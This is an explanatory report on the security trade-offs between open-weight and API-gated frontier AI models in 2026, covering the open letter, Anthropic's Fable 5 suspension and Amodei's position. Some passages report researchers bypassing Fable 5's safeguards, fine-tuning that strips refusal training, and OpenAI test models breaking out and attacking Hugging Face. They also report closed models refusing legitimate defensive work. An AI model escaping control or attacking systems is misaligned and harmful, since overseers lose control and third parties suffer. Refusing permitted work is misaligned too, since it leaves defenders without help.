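# Open-weight and API-gated frontier models: security trade-offs and the limits of security through obscurity

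## Weights, APIs and security through obscurity: the basic terms

Companies that build large AI models offer them to the public in two main ways. With an open-weight model, the company publishes the weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, as a file that anyone can download. With an API-gated, or closed, model, the company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. Outsiders can reach the model only through an API (application programming interface), a channel the company controls that lets their software send requests and receive the model's answers.

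People disagree about whether open weights or API access is better for security. Nobody can recall published weights or monitor how others use them, which worries those who fear AI-assisted hacking or weapons work. But cryptographers learned long ago that a system that is safe only while its workings stay secret tends not to stay safe for long, so some advocates of open weights see the API gate as little more than security through obscurity.

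### What weights are and what it takes to run them

In a language model, a program converts text into numbers and combines them with the model's weights, layer after layer, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve these predictions. The program is fairly short and often public, so nearly all the difference between a strong model and a useless one is in the weights, and anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.

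Running a model this way does require enough hardware, though. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. According to the model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, only 104 billion of them are used for a given token, but the next token may need different ones, so all 2.8 trillion have to be in fast memory at once. Spheron, a company that rents out computing power, puts the file at 1,561 gigabytes, even in a compressed format that uses about four bits for most weights. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips can barely hold it, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide from the makers of a free program for running models. On the older B200 chips, the minimum is 16. GLM-5.3, another large Chinese model, needs less hardware. vLLM's *GLM 5.3* has a recipe for running it on a single server with eight B200s, though the uncompressed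 version needs several servers.

Few people own such machines, but anyone with a budget can rent them. On 12 November 2026, Spheron's cheapest rate for eight B300s was $53.92 an hour, or about $1,300 a day. Setting up the model takes a few typed commands. Moonshot AI's download page for K3's successor, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists them ready to copy. The cost therefore keeps out the casually curious but probably few others, since a mid-sized company or a criminal group that expects a return can pay it. Users who would rather not run a server can also buy API access to an open-weight model from one of the many firms that host it. The host then controls the API instead of the developer.

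### What the user gains and what the developer gives up

Suppose a hospital and a university laboratory both download a model. The laboratory can record the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a prompt and compare them across thousands of prompts, whereas an API customer usually sees only the finished answer. The hospital can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data, such as its own medical notes. Both can run the model without anyone outside knowing what they asked, and keep their copy for as long as they like. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists these among the main benefits of open weights, especially for people who could never pay to train a model themselves. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

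People who download a model's weights can also remove or bypass its safeguards, the measures meant to prevent misuse. Refusal training changes the weights to teach a model to decline harmful requests. The downloaded model keeps the resulting behaviour, but fine-tuning can remove it. Filters that screen requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns, and account bans run on the developer's servers, so a person who downloads the weights does not get them or can leave them switched off. Bengio and colleagues conclude that safeguards are "much easier to remove" from open-weight models than from closed ones, but note that many users will have neither the skill nor the wish to remove them.

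Developers can build some protections into a model, but they have to do so before release because they can do very little afterwards. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot AI cut hacking data before it published the model's weights.

Suppose a developer learns that a gang is using its model to write exploits, which are working code that uses a software flaw to break into or take over a system. If the model is behind an API, the developer can search its logs for the accounts involved and ban them, tighten the filters, limit how many requests new customers may send, and swap in a patched model overnight. If all that fails, it can withdraw the model. If it had published the weights, it could do none of this to the copies already out. It could release a safer version, but the gang would keep using the old one. It could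 also ask Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to take the file down. Bengio and colleagues think such removals hinder casual misusers. A motivated person could still find a copy elsewhere.

Developers of open-weight models keep one formal control, the licence. Lambert (2026), in the Harvard lecture *Open Language Models*, sorts the common licences. DeepSeek's terms let people use, modify and sell its models freely. Kimi K3's licence requires hosting businesses above a $20 million threshold to have a separate agreement, and the licences for Meta's Llama and Muse models list forbidden uses. Lambert notes that courts have not tested much of this. Licences also deter only people who worry about being sued, so they can influence companies but have little effect on criminals.

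Restricting a model to an API slows misuse and copying but doesn't fully prevent them. Some users find jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Rivals can collect a closed model's answers and train their own model on them, a technique called distillation, which copies some of the model's ability without access to its weights. Anyone who stole the weights would have the same control over the model as someone who downloads an open-weight one.

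### The steps between closed and open

Most real releases fall somewhere between a model nobody outside may use and one whose every ingredient is public. Bengio and colleagues lay out seven levels of access. One useful addition is trusted access, where a developer gives a capable or less restricted model only to vetted users such as security teams. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites Anthropic's Mythos, which the company held back from the public over its hacking ability and shared with selected organisations instead. With that step added and a few neighbouring ones merged, the range looks like this:

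| Level of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | Everything | Flamingo (Google) |
| Trusted access | Vetted users send requests, sometimes with fewer filters in the way | Choose the users, log what they do, drop them | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
| Public API | Anyone with an account sends requests from their own software | Log, filter, limit, ban, patch, withdraw | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) |
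| API with fine-tuning | The same, and train a private variant on the developer's servers | The same, and screen the training data | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Downloadable weights | Run, study, change, share and keep the model | Publish a newer version, enforce the licence | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI), Ergo (Amazon) |
| Fully open release | The same, and study or repeat the training from published data and code | The same, under whatever licence applies | Olmo 3 (Ai2), Pythia (EleutherAI) |

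The main division in model access is between API fine-tuning and downloadable weights. Zhang, drawing on earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, lists five things that set a model apart once its weights are public: more people can get it, they can customise it more deeply, they can adapt and run it locally, the developer can't take it back, and the developer can't monitor its use. With API fine-tuning and more restricted forms of access, the developer can still withdraw the model. Moonshot AI went from API access to downloadable weights with Kimi K3.1 Pro in under two weeks. Its launch post, *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, offered the model through the company's apps and API and promised the weights by 4 November 2026. The company released them that day, and until then it could still have decided not to.

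Everyday speech tends to blur the difference between the last two rows. Journalists and companies often call any downloadable model "open source", but most such releases include neither the training data nor the training code, and many have licence conditions that open-source software does not allow. The difference matters less for misuse, since the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model. It matters more to someone who wants to check what went into the model, for instance whether anybody planted a hidden behaviour in the training data.

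### Kerckhoffs's principle

Security through obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works. The opposite principle comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs, who published a set of rules for military ciphers in 1883. His second rule was that it should do no harm if the enemy captured a codebook or cipher device. The mathematician Claude Shannon later summarized this as "the enemy knows the system", and modern textbooks say that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public.

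Two clinics that want to exchange patient records could invent a private scramble, such as writing each line backwards and then replacing every vowel with the next one. Once a clerk leaves or an outsider works out the method from a few samples, every record they have sent is readable and they need a new scheme. A safer choice is a standard cipher whose full design is public, with a random 128-bit key. An attacker who knows the design still faces about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. If the key leaks, records sent under it are exposed, but the clinics can pick a new key in a second and keep the same software.

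Both pairs depend on a secret, but the second pair has chosen a small one that is easy to replace, which is the main practical point of the principle. The principle doesn't require publishing everything, and engineers often hide details as an extra layer on top of defences that would hold without it. A useful test is to ask what an attacker would gain if the secret got out, and how hard it would be for the defender to recover.

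The test gives different results for different parts of an API-gated model. Customers' passwords and access codes are like keys, because the developer can cancel a stolen one and issue another. An unpublished list of phrases that trigger a filter is plainly obscurity, and if the filter fails once people know the list, it was a weak filter. The weights fit neither category well. They are far too expensive to replace like a key, and they are more than a description of how some protection works, because a person who obtains them obtains the capability itself. Locking up something valuable is ordinary access control, but whether a particular restriction counts as obscurity depends on how it is enforced.

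### Three questions in one word

Arguments about open weights often go wrong because "security" stands for at least three different things.

One kind of security is resistance to attack, which is how well the model withstands outsiders who try to make it misbehave, either with a jailbreak or by planting instructions in a web page or email that the model will read for a user. Kerckhoffs was writing about this sort of problem. Published weights let many more people look for flaws, and Bengio and colleagues think this makes it more likely, though not certain, that someone will find them. Attackers can look too, and what they learn from an open-weight model may help them attack similar closed ones.

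The safety of third parties is a separate matter. These are people or organizations that don't use the model but may be harmed by what others do with it, such as a bank whose systems a gang breaks into. A model can resist outside attack perfectly and still endanger them if the person running it has bad intentions. Since criminals already have search engines, hacking tools and older models, many analysts look at marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do. Marginal risk is hard to estimate, and Bengio and colleagues also warn that a series of releases that each add a little risk can together add a lot.

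Dependability concerns whether the people who build on a model can trust it with their data, check how it behaves, and count on having it next year. An API customer relies on the developer not to read or lose its data, change the model without notice, raise the price or cut off the account. When Amazon (2026) announced its open-weight model Ergo, it said customers ask for such models because they want control, whether to run them on their own hardware or to customise them with their own data.

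These can conflict within a single release. The hospital that runs a downloaded model keeps its patients' records in the building, and no supplier can take the model away. But if researchers discover a way to hijack that model, the hospital's own staff have to hear of the flaw and install a new version, because nobody can push a fix to them. The gang that threatens the hospital also has the same file. People who disagree about whether the release is good for security may therefore each be right about the aspect they have in mind.

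### Open and closed models in late 2026

At the start of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are API-gated, and the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, trail by some months. Researchers call this delay the capability lag, which is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. On the general index used in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on 3 December. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the closed frontier, and Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was about six. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, puts the lag in hacking skills at six to seven months. The gap also varies considerably by task. In Amazon's own runs, Kimi K3.1 Pro narrowly beat Fable 5.2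 on one software-engineering test, 77.9 to 75.2, but scored only about half as high on a test of scientific computing, 35.7 to 70.2. All these comparisons exclude any stronger models that developers keep for internal use.

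## The case that open weights make systems safer

On 24 July 2026, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. Much of the letter is about competition and American leadership, but the signatories also argue that open weights can make AI safer and that closed models have dangers of their own.

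The letter names no author. Willison (2026) writes in *Open letters about AI development* that Microsoft "shepherded" it, while Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that Nvidia and Microsoft led the coalition. The letter came out a week after Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, which had prompted officials in Washington to talk of a crackdown on Chinese AI.

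Meta, IBM, Mozilla, Hugging Face and the security company CrowdStrike were among the first to sign the letter. OpenAI and Google signed within days, as Perrigo (2026) reported in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, but Anthropic did not. Willison put the total at 235 signatories on 2 August, and Microsoft's copy listed more than 270 a day later.

Many signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Wider use drives sales of Nvidia's chips, as Shepard notes, and brings users to Hugging Face's model-sharing platform. Artzi adds in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia benefits when many firms train and run models and none grows strong enough to develop its own chips. OpenAI signed while keeping its strongest models behind an API, so signing commits a company to little more than opposing a ban.

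### The letter's claims about security

The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including modified versions that are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need "models with comparable capabilities" because attackers also use advanced AI. A security team can use such a model to search its own software for flaws, rehearse an attack, or work out from the logs what an intruder did.

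Doing this through an API is difficult because many of the requests look just like an attacker's. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set Claude Fable 5's filters to block ambiguous requests, such as those to find security flaws, and even some that are probably harmless. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, to investigate its July breach after American closed models rejected its requests for help.

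A team that has the weights can set its own rules. Trusted access could also solve the problem if developers admit the right teams quickly enough. The claim therefore depends on how many defenders the vetted lists leave out, and the signatories give no figure.

The signatories also say that open models let many teams find and fix vulnerabilities. This could mean flaws in the model itself or flaws in other software that people find by using the model, and the case for openness is different for each. Outsiders who have the weights can run any test they like on the model and publish the results without the developer's permission. The signatories compare this to open-source software, but finding a flaw in a model mostly helps people who then switch to a corrected version.

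With other software, the evidence for openness is less direct. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high-severity. But InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos, whose weights were never published, found 23,019 issues, 6,202 of them high or critical. The counts may not be comparable, but a developer can clearly run a large search for flaws with a closed model. Publishing the weights lets a small software project run its own search without applying for access.

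The signatories also claim that closed models can be "breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". An API customer can't tell whether the developer has quietly changed the model or whether someone has stolen the weights. Even the developer may not know what its model is doing. Perrigo reports that OpenAI's staff were unaware for several days that models in an internal test had broken out and attacked Hugging Face. This supports the signatories' point that closed models can fail unseen, but publishing the weights would not obviously have helped anyone notice sooner. Independent audits or a duty to report incidents seem to address the problem more directly, and both are possible with closed models.

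Finally, the signatories warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", parts whose breakdown stops the whole system. If thousands of banks and hospitals depend on one company's API, an outage or sudden withdrawal disrupts them all at once. Organisations that run their own copies avoid that risk, but if they all use the same popular model, they still share its flaws.

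### Power in few hands

Some supporters of open weights care more about who controls the technology than about outages. A company that holds the only copy of a powerful model decides who may use it, at what price and for what. A government that wants to control how such models are used needs to pressure only a few companies. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change considers preventing a mass concentration of power the clearest argument for open models and wants people to treat the technology as a public good. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes a similar argument from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who plans to spread "personal superintelligence" widely as a safeguard against control by a handful of companies and governments.

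Anthropic announced Mythos but gave it to only a few partners. In response, Nathan Lambert, who used to build open models at the research institute Ai2 and now writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that the world could not keep relying on one private company to determine the security of essential infrastructure. Anthropic was choosing which organisations got help finding their security flaws first, and everyone else had to accept its choices, however good they were.

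This argument can hold even if there is evidence that open weights increase misuse, because how much misuse to accept is a question of values. A person may accept somewhat more cybercrime to keep a few firms from controlling the most important technology of the age, just as many people accept some crime in exchange for limits on police power.

The argument depends on open weights spreading power in practice, which they do only to a limited extent. The strongest models are still closed, and the largest open ones need expensive servers, usually with Nvidia chips. Publishing weights reduces the power of the companies that train models, but it may increase Nvidia's.

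### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Six weeks before the letter, supporters of open weights got a clear example of restricted access. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards so that the partners can use it for defensive security work.

The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, which relied on export controls (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all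 users, including Americans.

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Officials feared that hostile actors could also bypass the safeguards, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Anthropic thought this was an overreaction. In its tests, weaker models, including Moonshot AI's older Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result.

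On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, though Anthropic's foreign security partners were still waiting for Mythos. Fable came back to ordinary users with a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

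Advocates of open models drew the lesson quickly. On 13 June, the day after the order, Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, launched GLM-5.2 with the words "The path to AGI must never be enclosed by high walls" (quoted in Invezz, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most mental work. Willison thought that what had happened to Fable gave the letter's signatories reason to worry about limits on open weights.

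The episode is strong evidence that API access is less dependable than downloaded weights. A single order took a model away from all its users within hours, including security teams that Anthropic had already vetted, and no government could do that to copies people had downloaded. It is weaker evidence that gating made anyone less safe. Customers kept all of Anthropic's other models, and if Anthropic's tests were right, those could do the routine defensive work in the Amazon report. Partners who needed Mythos itself had a stronger complaint. People who take the government's fear seriously can also see gating as a success, since officials could act on a suspected danger and reverse the decision after a fix. Anthropic objected to how the government had used this power, but still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear legal process.

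### The argument step by step

Supporters also rely on a rule about who has to prove what. The signatories want protections to follow "real and demonstrated harms". AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* states the rule more fully: governments should allow powerful open models by default, and restrict them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. With that added, the case looks like this:

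| Premise | Fact or value? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers will get capable AI whether or not one country allows open weights | Fact | A ban that clearly slowed attackers down |
| Defenders gain at least as much as attackers from models anyone can run | Fact | Attacks that outpace repairs after strong releases |
| API gates shut out defenders who need capable models | Fact | Trusted-access schemes that quickly admit most of them |
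| Outsiders with the weights find flaws that developers miss, and models get safer as a result | Fact | Few such finds, or users who stay on flawed versions |
| Closed models leak and fail often enough that gates prevent little harm | Fact | Gates that keep stopping serious misuse |
| Concentrated control of AI is dangerous enough to justify some extra misuse | Mostly value | Open weights that leave control just as concentrated |
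| Those who want restrictions must first show harm | Value | No measurement settles it, but irreversible harm is a reason to reject it |
| **Conclusion:** governments should allow open weights, which make the world safer overall | Both | |

It is easier to argue against banning open weights than to show that publishing them makes people safer. In *6 months to live for open models* (2026), Lambert argues that if America bans a model and China doesn't, criminals can still get it easily while law-abiding American defenders lose it. If so, a ban is a bad idea even if the world would have been safer had nobody published the weights. To show that publishing them makes people safer, supporters need to show that defenders gain at least as much as attackers, or that other benefits make up for the difference.

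The rule about proof is the part a cautious reader is most likely to reject. With most products, a regulator can wait for signs of harm and then order a recall, but published weights cannot be recalled.

### Where supporters differ

When he shared the letter on X, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that "the world needs both frontier closed models and frontier open models" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*). According to Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026), Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September that the danger is asymmetry. He argued for open AI on the grounds that closed models had failed to defend his company.

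Z.ai also presents its models as tools for defenders, and wrote that an open world needs "an open shield". It trained GLM-5.3 to find security flaws. But when it announced the model on 14 August, it held the weights back for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. This short period of trusted access gave defenders a head start that neither Huang's post nor the letter calls for. Moonshot AI, by contrast, cut hacking data before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro. That may make the model less useful to criminals, but if defenders need models as capable as the attackers', it also makes the model less useful for defence.

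Lambert is the most cautious of the group, although Interconnects signed the letter. "APIs aren't magically secure", he wrote in July, noting that outsiders had got into Mythos even while Anthropic was limiting it to a few partners. He also expected relatively little harm if Anthropic published Mythos's weights. Yet in *Kimi K3: The open-weights escalation* (2026) he calls it "incredibly safe" for the best models to stay closed for several months before similar open ones appear, and says that releasing the weights of a model alone at the frontier would pose serious risks. He also concedes that hacking may turn out to be a red line beyond which publishing a model becomes morally grey. Lambert wants society to use the months of closed access to prepare, so his argument depends on API gates working reasonably well during that time.

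## The case for keeping the most capable models behind an API

Lambert's plan to prepare during months of closed access works only if developers keep the best models closed for that long. Some developers and safety researchers want this to be normal practice for the most capable models. Their main reason is that a developer can change course later if the model is behind an API, but not after publishing the weights.

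### Structured access

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that AI researchers debating which parts of their work to publish and which to withhold were overlooking a better option. A file of weights is information that anyone can copy, but it is also a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. Shevlane called this structured access and compared it to a keycard that opens only certain rooms of a building. OpenAI's GPT-3, which the company sold through an API, was an early example.

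Keeping a model behind an API requires two sets of controls. Use controls limit who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop people from altering the model, or building their own version, to escape the use controls. A developer that publishes the weights gives up the second set and can't enforce the first without it. Similarly, a laboratory that prints DNA to order can screen each order for dangerous sequences, but screening gets much harder once customers have their own DNA printers.

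Withholding only part of a system tends to work badly. Researchers at Microsoft worried that their chatbot DialoGPT would give offensive answers, so they published the model without the final piece of code that produces text. Users couldn't generate text without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online had full use of the model. Shevlane concluded that no level of disclosure lets people do only good things with a model, because they know either too little to use it at all or enough to use it however they like.

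Shevlane also considered it a serious problem that developers can't take back what they have published, because a technology's effects are hard to forecast. A model that is harmless at release may become dangerous later if somebody builds a tool that complements it or more people want to misuse it.

Structured access doesn't require secrecy about how a model works. Shevlane thinks blanket secrecy is usually unnecessary, and suggests that developers let outside researchers test private models and see the results. In theory, a company could publish the full design of its filters and monitoring and withhold only the weights. That would follow the spirit of Kerckhoffs's principle, provided the filters still worked once attackers had read the design.

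### Why the two mistakes differ

Suppose a developer has finished a model and doesn't know whether it is dangerous, meaning capable enough to help with serious attacks. The developer can publish the weights now or offer the model through an API for the time being. The numbers in this table are invented, and higher numbers mean worse outcomes.

| | The model is dangerous | The model is harmless |
|---|---|---|
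| **Publish the weights now** | Attackers can keep it for good (100) | Everyone benefits at once (0) |
| **Use an API for now** | Some misuse before the developer tightens the filters or withdraws the model (10) | Users wait for weights that the developer can still publish (5) |

Suppose that gating a harmless model causes a loss of 5, gating a dangerous one a loss of 10, and publishing a dangerous one a loss of 100. The developer can correct needless gating by publishing later, but it can't reverse publication. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, the expected loss is 100*p* from publishing and 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) from gating. The two are equal when *p* is about 5%, so under these assumptions the developer should keep the model behind an API unless it is at least 95% sure that the model is harmless.

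More generally, publishing is the better choice when *p* is below *B* / (*B* + *L*). Here *B* is the cost of gating a harmless model, and *L* is the harm that the gate prevents if the model is dangerous. In the table, *B* is 5 and *L* is 90. Critics of gating can dispute both numbers:

- If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, the gate prevents little. With *L* at 10 instead of 90, publishing is better whenever *p* is below 33%.
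- If the gate shuts out many defenders and leaves hospitals and banks dependent on one supplier, it costs more. With *B* at 40 and *L* back at 90, the threshold is 31%.
- If both are true, the threshold rises to 80%, and the developer should publish even a model that is probably dangerous.
- If defenders gain more from the weights than attackers do, even when the model is dangerous, *L* is negative. Publishing is then better at every probability.

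The fact that released weights can't be recalled is a strong reason for caution only if gating would prevent a good share of the harm. Gating can also do permanent damage. If a company suffers a break-in because its security team couldn't get the model, releasing the weights a year later won't undo it. Supporters of gating can answer that giving trusted security teams access reduces this risk.

Lambert thinks *L* was small for Claude Mythos. In autumn 2026 he wrote that if its weights had got out in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more break-ins but no sudden jump in risk. His evidence was that GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level of hacking skill, and little had visibly changed more than a month after its weights came out. A wave of critical software flaws then came to light, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*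 (2026), Lambert largely stood by his claim but admitted to being nervous about it.

The calm after GLM-5.3's release is weaker evidence that open weights are safe than it looks, because defenders had more than four months to prepare between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos and the release. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's trusted-access programme, Project Glasswing, had helped them find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. An open release in April would not have given them that time.

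### Amodei's statement of 27 July

Three days after the open letter, Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and critics had accused Anthropic of wanting one. Amodei wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers.

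Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build models stronger than America's and use them to gain military superiority or repress its own people. That danger is the same whether or not anyone publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army. His second fear is that people will use models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue aims their makers didn't intend. He thinks open weights may add to this second risk because developers lose control of them. But banning American businesses from using open-weight models wouldn't help, since those businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

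He asked for three other measures:

- The US should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets Chinese companies build better models than their supply of chips would otherwise allow.
- All sufficiently capable models, open and closed, should go through mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, could be exempt.

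Amodei would thus choose between open and closed models based on tests of whether open models carry extra risk and whether developers can reduce it. He points to early research on making open weights safer. Under such a rule, a developer would presumably still have to withhold the weights of a dangerous model if nobody could make them safe to publish. Amodei also concedes that testing would have to be global to work, and so would need China's agreement. He thinks agreement may be possible on biological weapons, which threaten China as well.

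Amodei agreed with much of the open letter, including that open weights widen access, strengthen competition and give customers more control. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defending against such a weapon would take years even in the best case, as the American effort to produce Covid-19 vaccines showed.

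Amodei's point about viruses is a good counterexample to the claim that open weights always favor defenders, but the letter's supporters could accept it and still argue that open weights help in software, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw within hours. Amodei wants tests before release to settle such questions. Tests can measure what a model can do, but they can't easily show whether attackers or defenders will gain more, because that also depends on how fast hospitals and software companies respond.

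### The warning about hacking

OpenAI signed the open letter, but its president, Greg Brockman, soon warned about open models that are good at hacking. In his 17 August post, *The Defender's Window*, he explained that OpenAI had begun earlier in the year to release its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders, to give them an advantage. Other companies had since published models only a few months behind OpenAI's. He expected the next such model, due at the end of August, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He didn't name it, but The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills* notes that his post links to GLM-5.3.

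Most of Brockman's post advises companies on finding and fixing their flaws before attackers do, and he doesn't ask anyone to ban or delay the model. He thinks AI may favour defenders in the long run. He says a publicly available OpenAI model found 13 problems on his own website in about 15 minutes and fixed them within roughly an hour. The site was simple, and Brockman was advertising his company's product, but the example suggests that some defensive work needs neither published weights nor special access. For harder work, such as analysing malicious software, he tells security teams to get approval for OpenAI's trusted-access programme before an emergency.

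Some test results suggest that the alarm was premature, at least for the open models of early summer. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involve attacking software. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choosing on the target. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so about 20 times on average. But GLM-5.3 did considerably better than K3 in Z.ai's own run of the same benchmark, scoring 54.4%, compared with 32.2% for K3 and 78.0% for Claude Mythos 5.

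SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risk, takes a firmer position than Brockman. It tested GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and found it only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI concludes that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He thinks attackers adapt faster than defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital needs longer.

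Opus's refusals are reassuring when a criminal is asking, but they also obstruct defenders, as Hugging Face found in July. SaferAI's result therefore supports an API gate for most users, but only if real defenders have a quick way to get past the refusals.

### Whether the gate protects the public or the business

API access also makes money, which has been a motive from the start. Shevlane acknowledged in 2022 that OpenAI put GPT-3 behind an API partly for commercial reasons. By August 2026, Anthropic was earning revenue at a rate of $65 billion a year, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026). Cheap open models that are nearly as good could take some of that revenue.

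David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of science advisers, is the best-known critic. He said in July that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition", according to *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He pointed out that American companies build on Chinese open models too. The AI start-up Thinking Machines and Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had both further trained Kimi K2.5 on their own data. He argued that officials would badly damage American open-source AI if they treated such models as stolen goods because of unproven claims about distillation.

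In August, Sacks accused Amodei of seeking regulatory capture, where a company uses fear of a technology to win rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals can. He called the proposed regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices notorious for their queues, and expected models to wait for approval while China carried on without such limits. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares the danger to makers of branded drugs designing an approval process so costly that generic drugs never reach the market.

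Amodei has answered the charge in two ways. In the July statement, he opposed a ban on Chinese open models. He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. In a post on X on 15 August, he argued that Anthropic designs its proposals to slow the leading companies and help smaller ones. California's AI safety law SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts companies below a $500 million threshold. The tests Anthropic favours would also be stricter for models at the frontier than for those behind it.

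These exemptions are a fair answer for start-ups, but less so for the companies whose open models compete most closely with Anthropic's, because Amodei supports testing open-weight models as they approach the frontier. His other two requests, chip controls and action on distillation, would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make the safety argument wrong, just as Nvidia's chip sales don't make the open letter wrong. But it does mean that outsiders should check the company's claims about danger, which is easier if an independent body runs the tests.

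Sacks also has an objection that doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives. He thinks Amodei sees frontier AI as too powerful to distribute, while he sees it as "too powerful to centralize". Amodei replies that AI tends to concentrate power anyway because it needs so much computation, and that open weights mostly shift power to whoever has the most chips.

Shevlane had raised a different doubt about spreading power through downloads. People who download a model can use it as they like, but they have no say over how anyone else uses it. If a city's police force and its residents can both download a surveillance system, the police will benefit far more from it. He would rather have governments or independent bodies set the rules for access than leave developers to decide alone. Amodei has likewise backed an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the body that supervises American stockbrokers. Such a regulator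 could limit what Anthropic or OpenAI decides on its own, but it would also be a new point of central control, which a government can use suddenly, as the order against Fable 5 showed.

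## The case for judging each release by the risk it adds

The open letter's signatories and Amodei disagree about which kind of access is safer. Other researchers think the question is too general to answer. A small open-weight model that summarises emails endangers almost nobody, while a gated model may endanger many people if its filters fail. These researchers would judge each release by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds.

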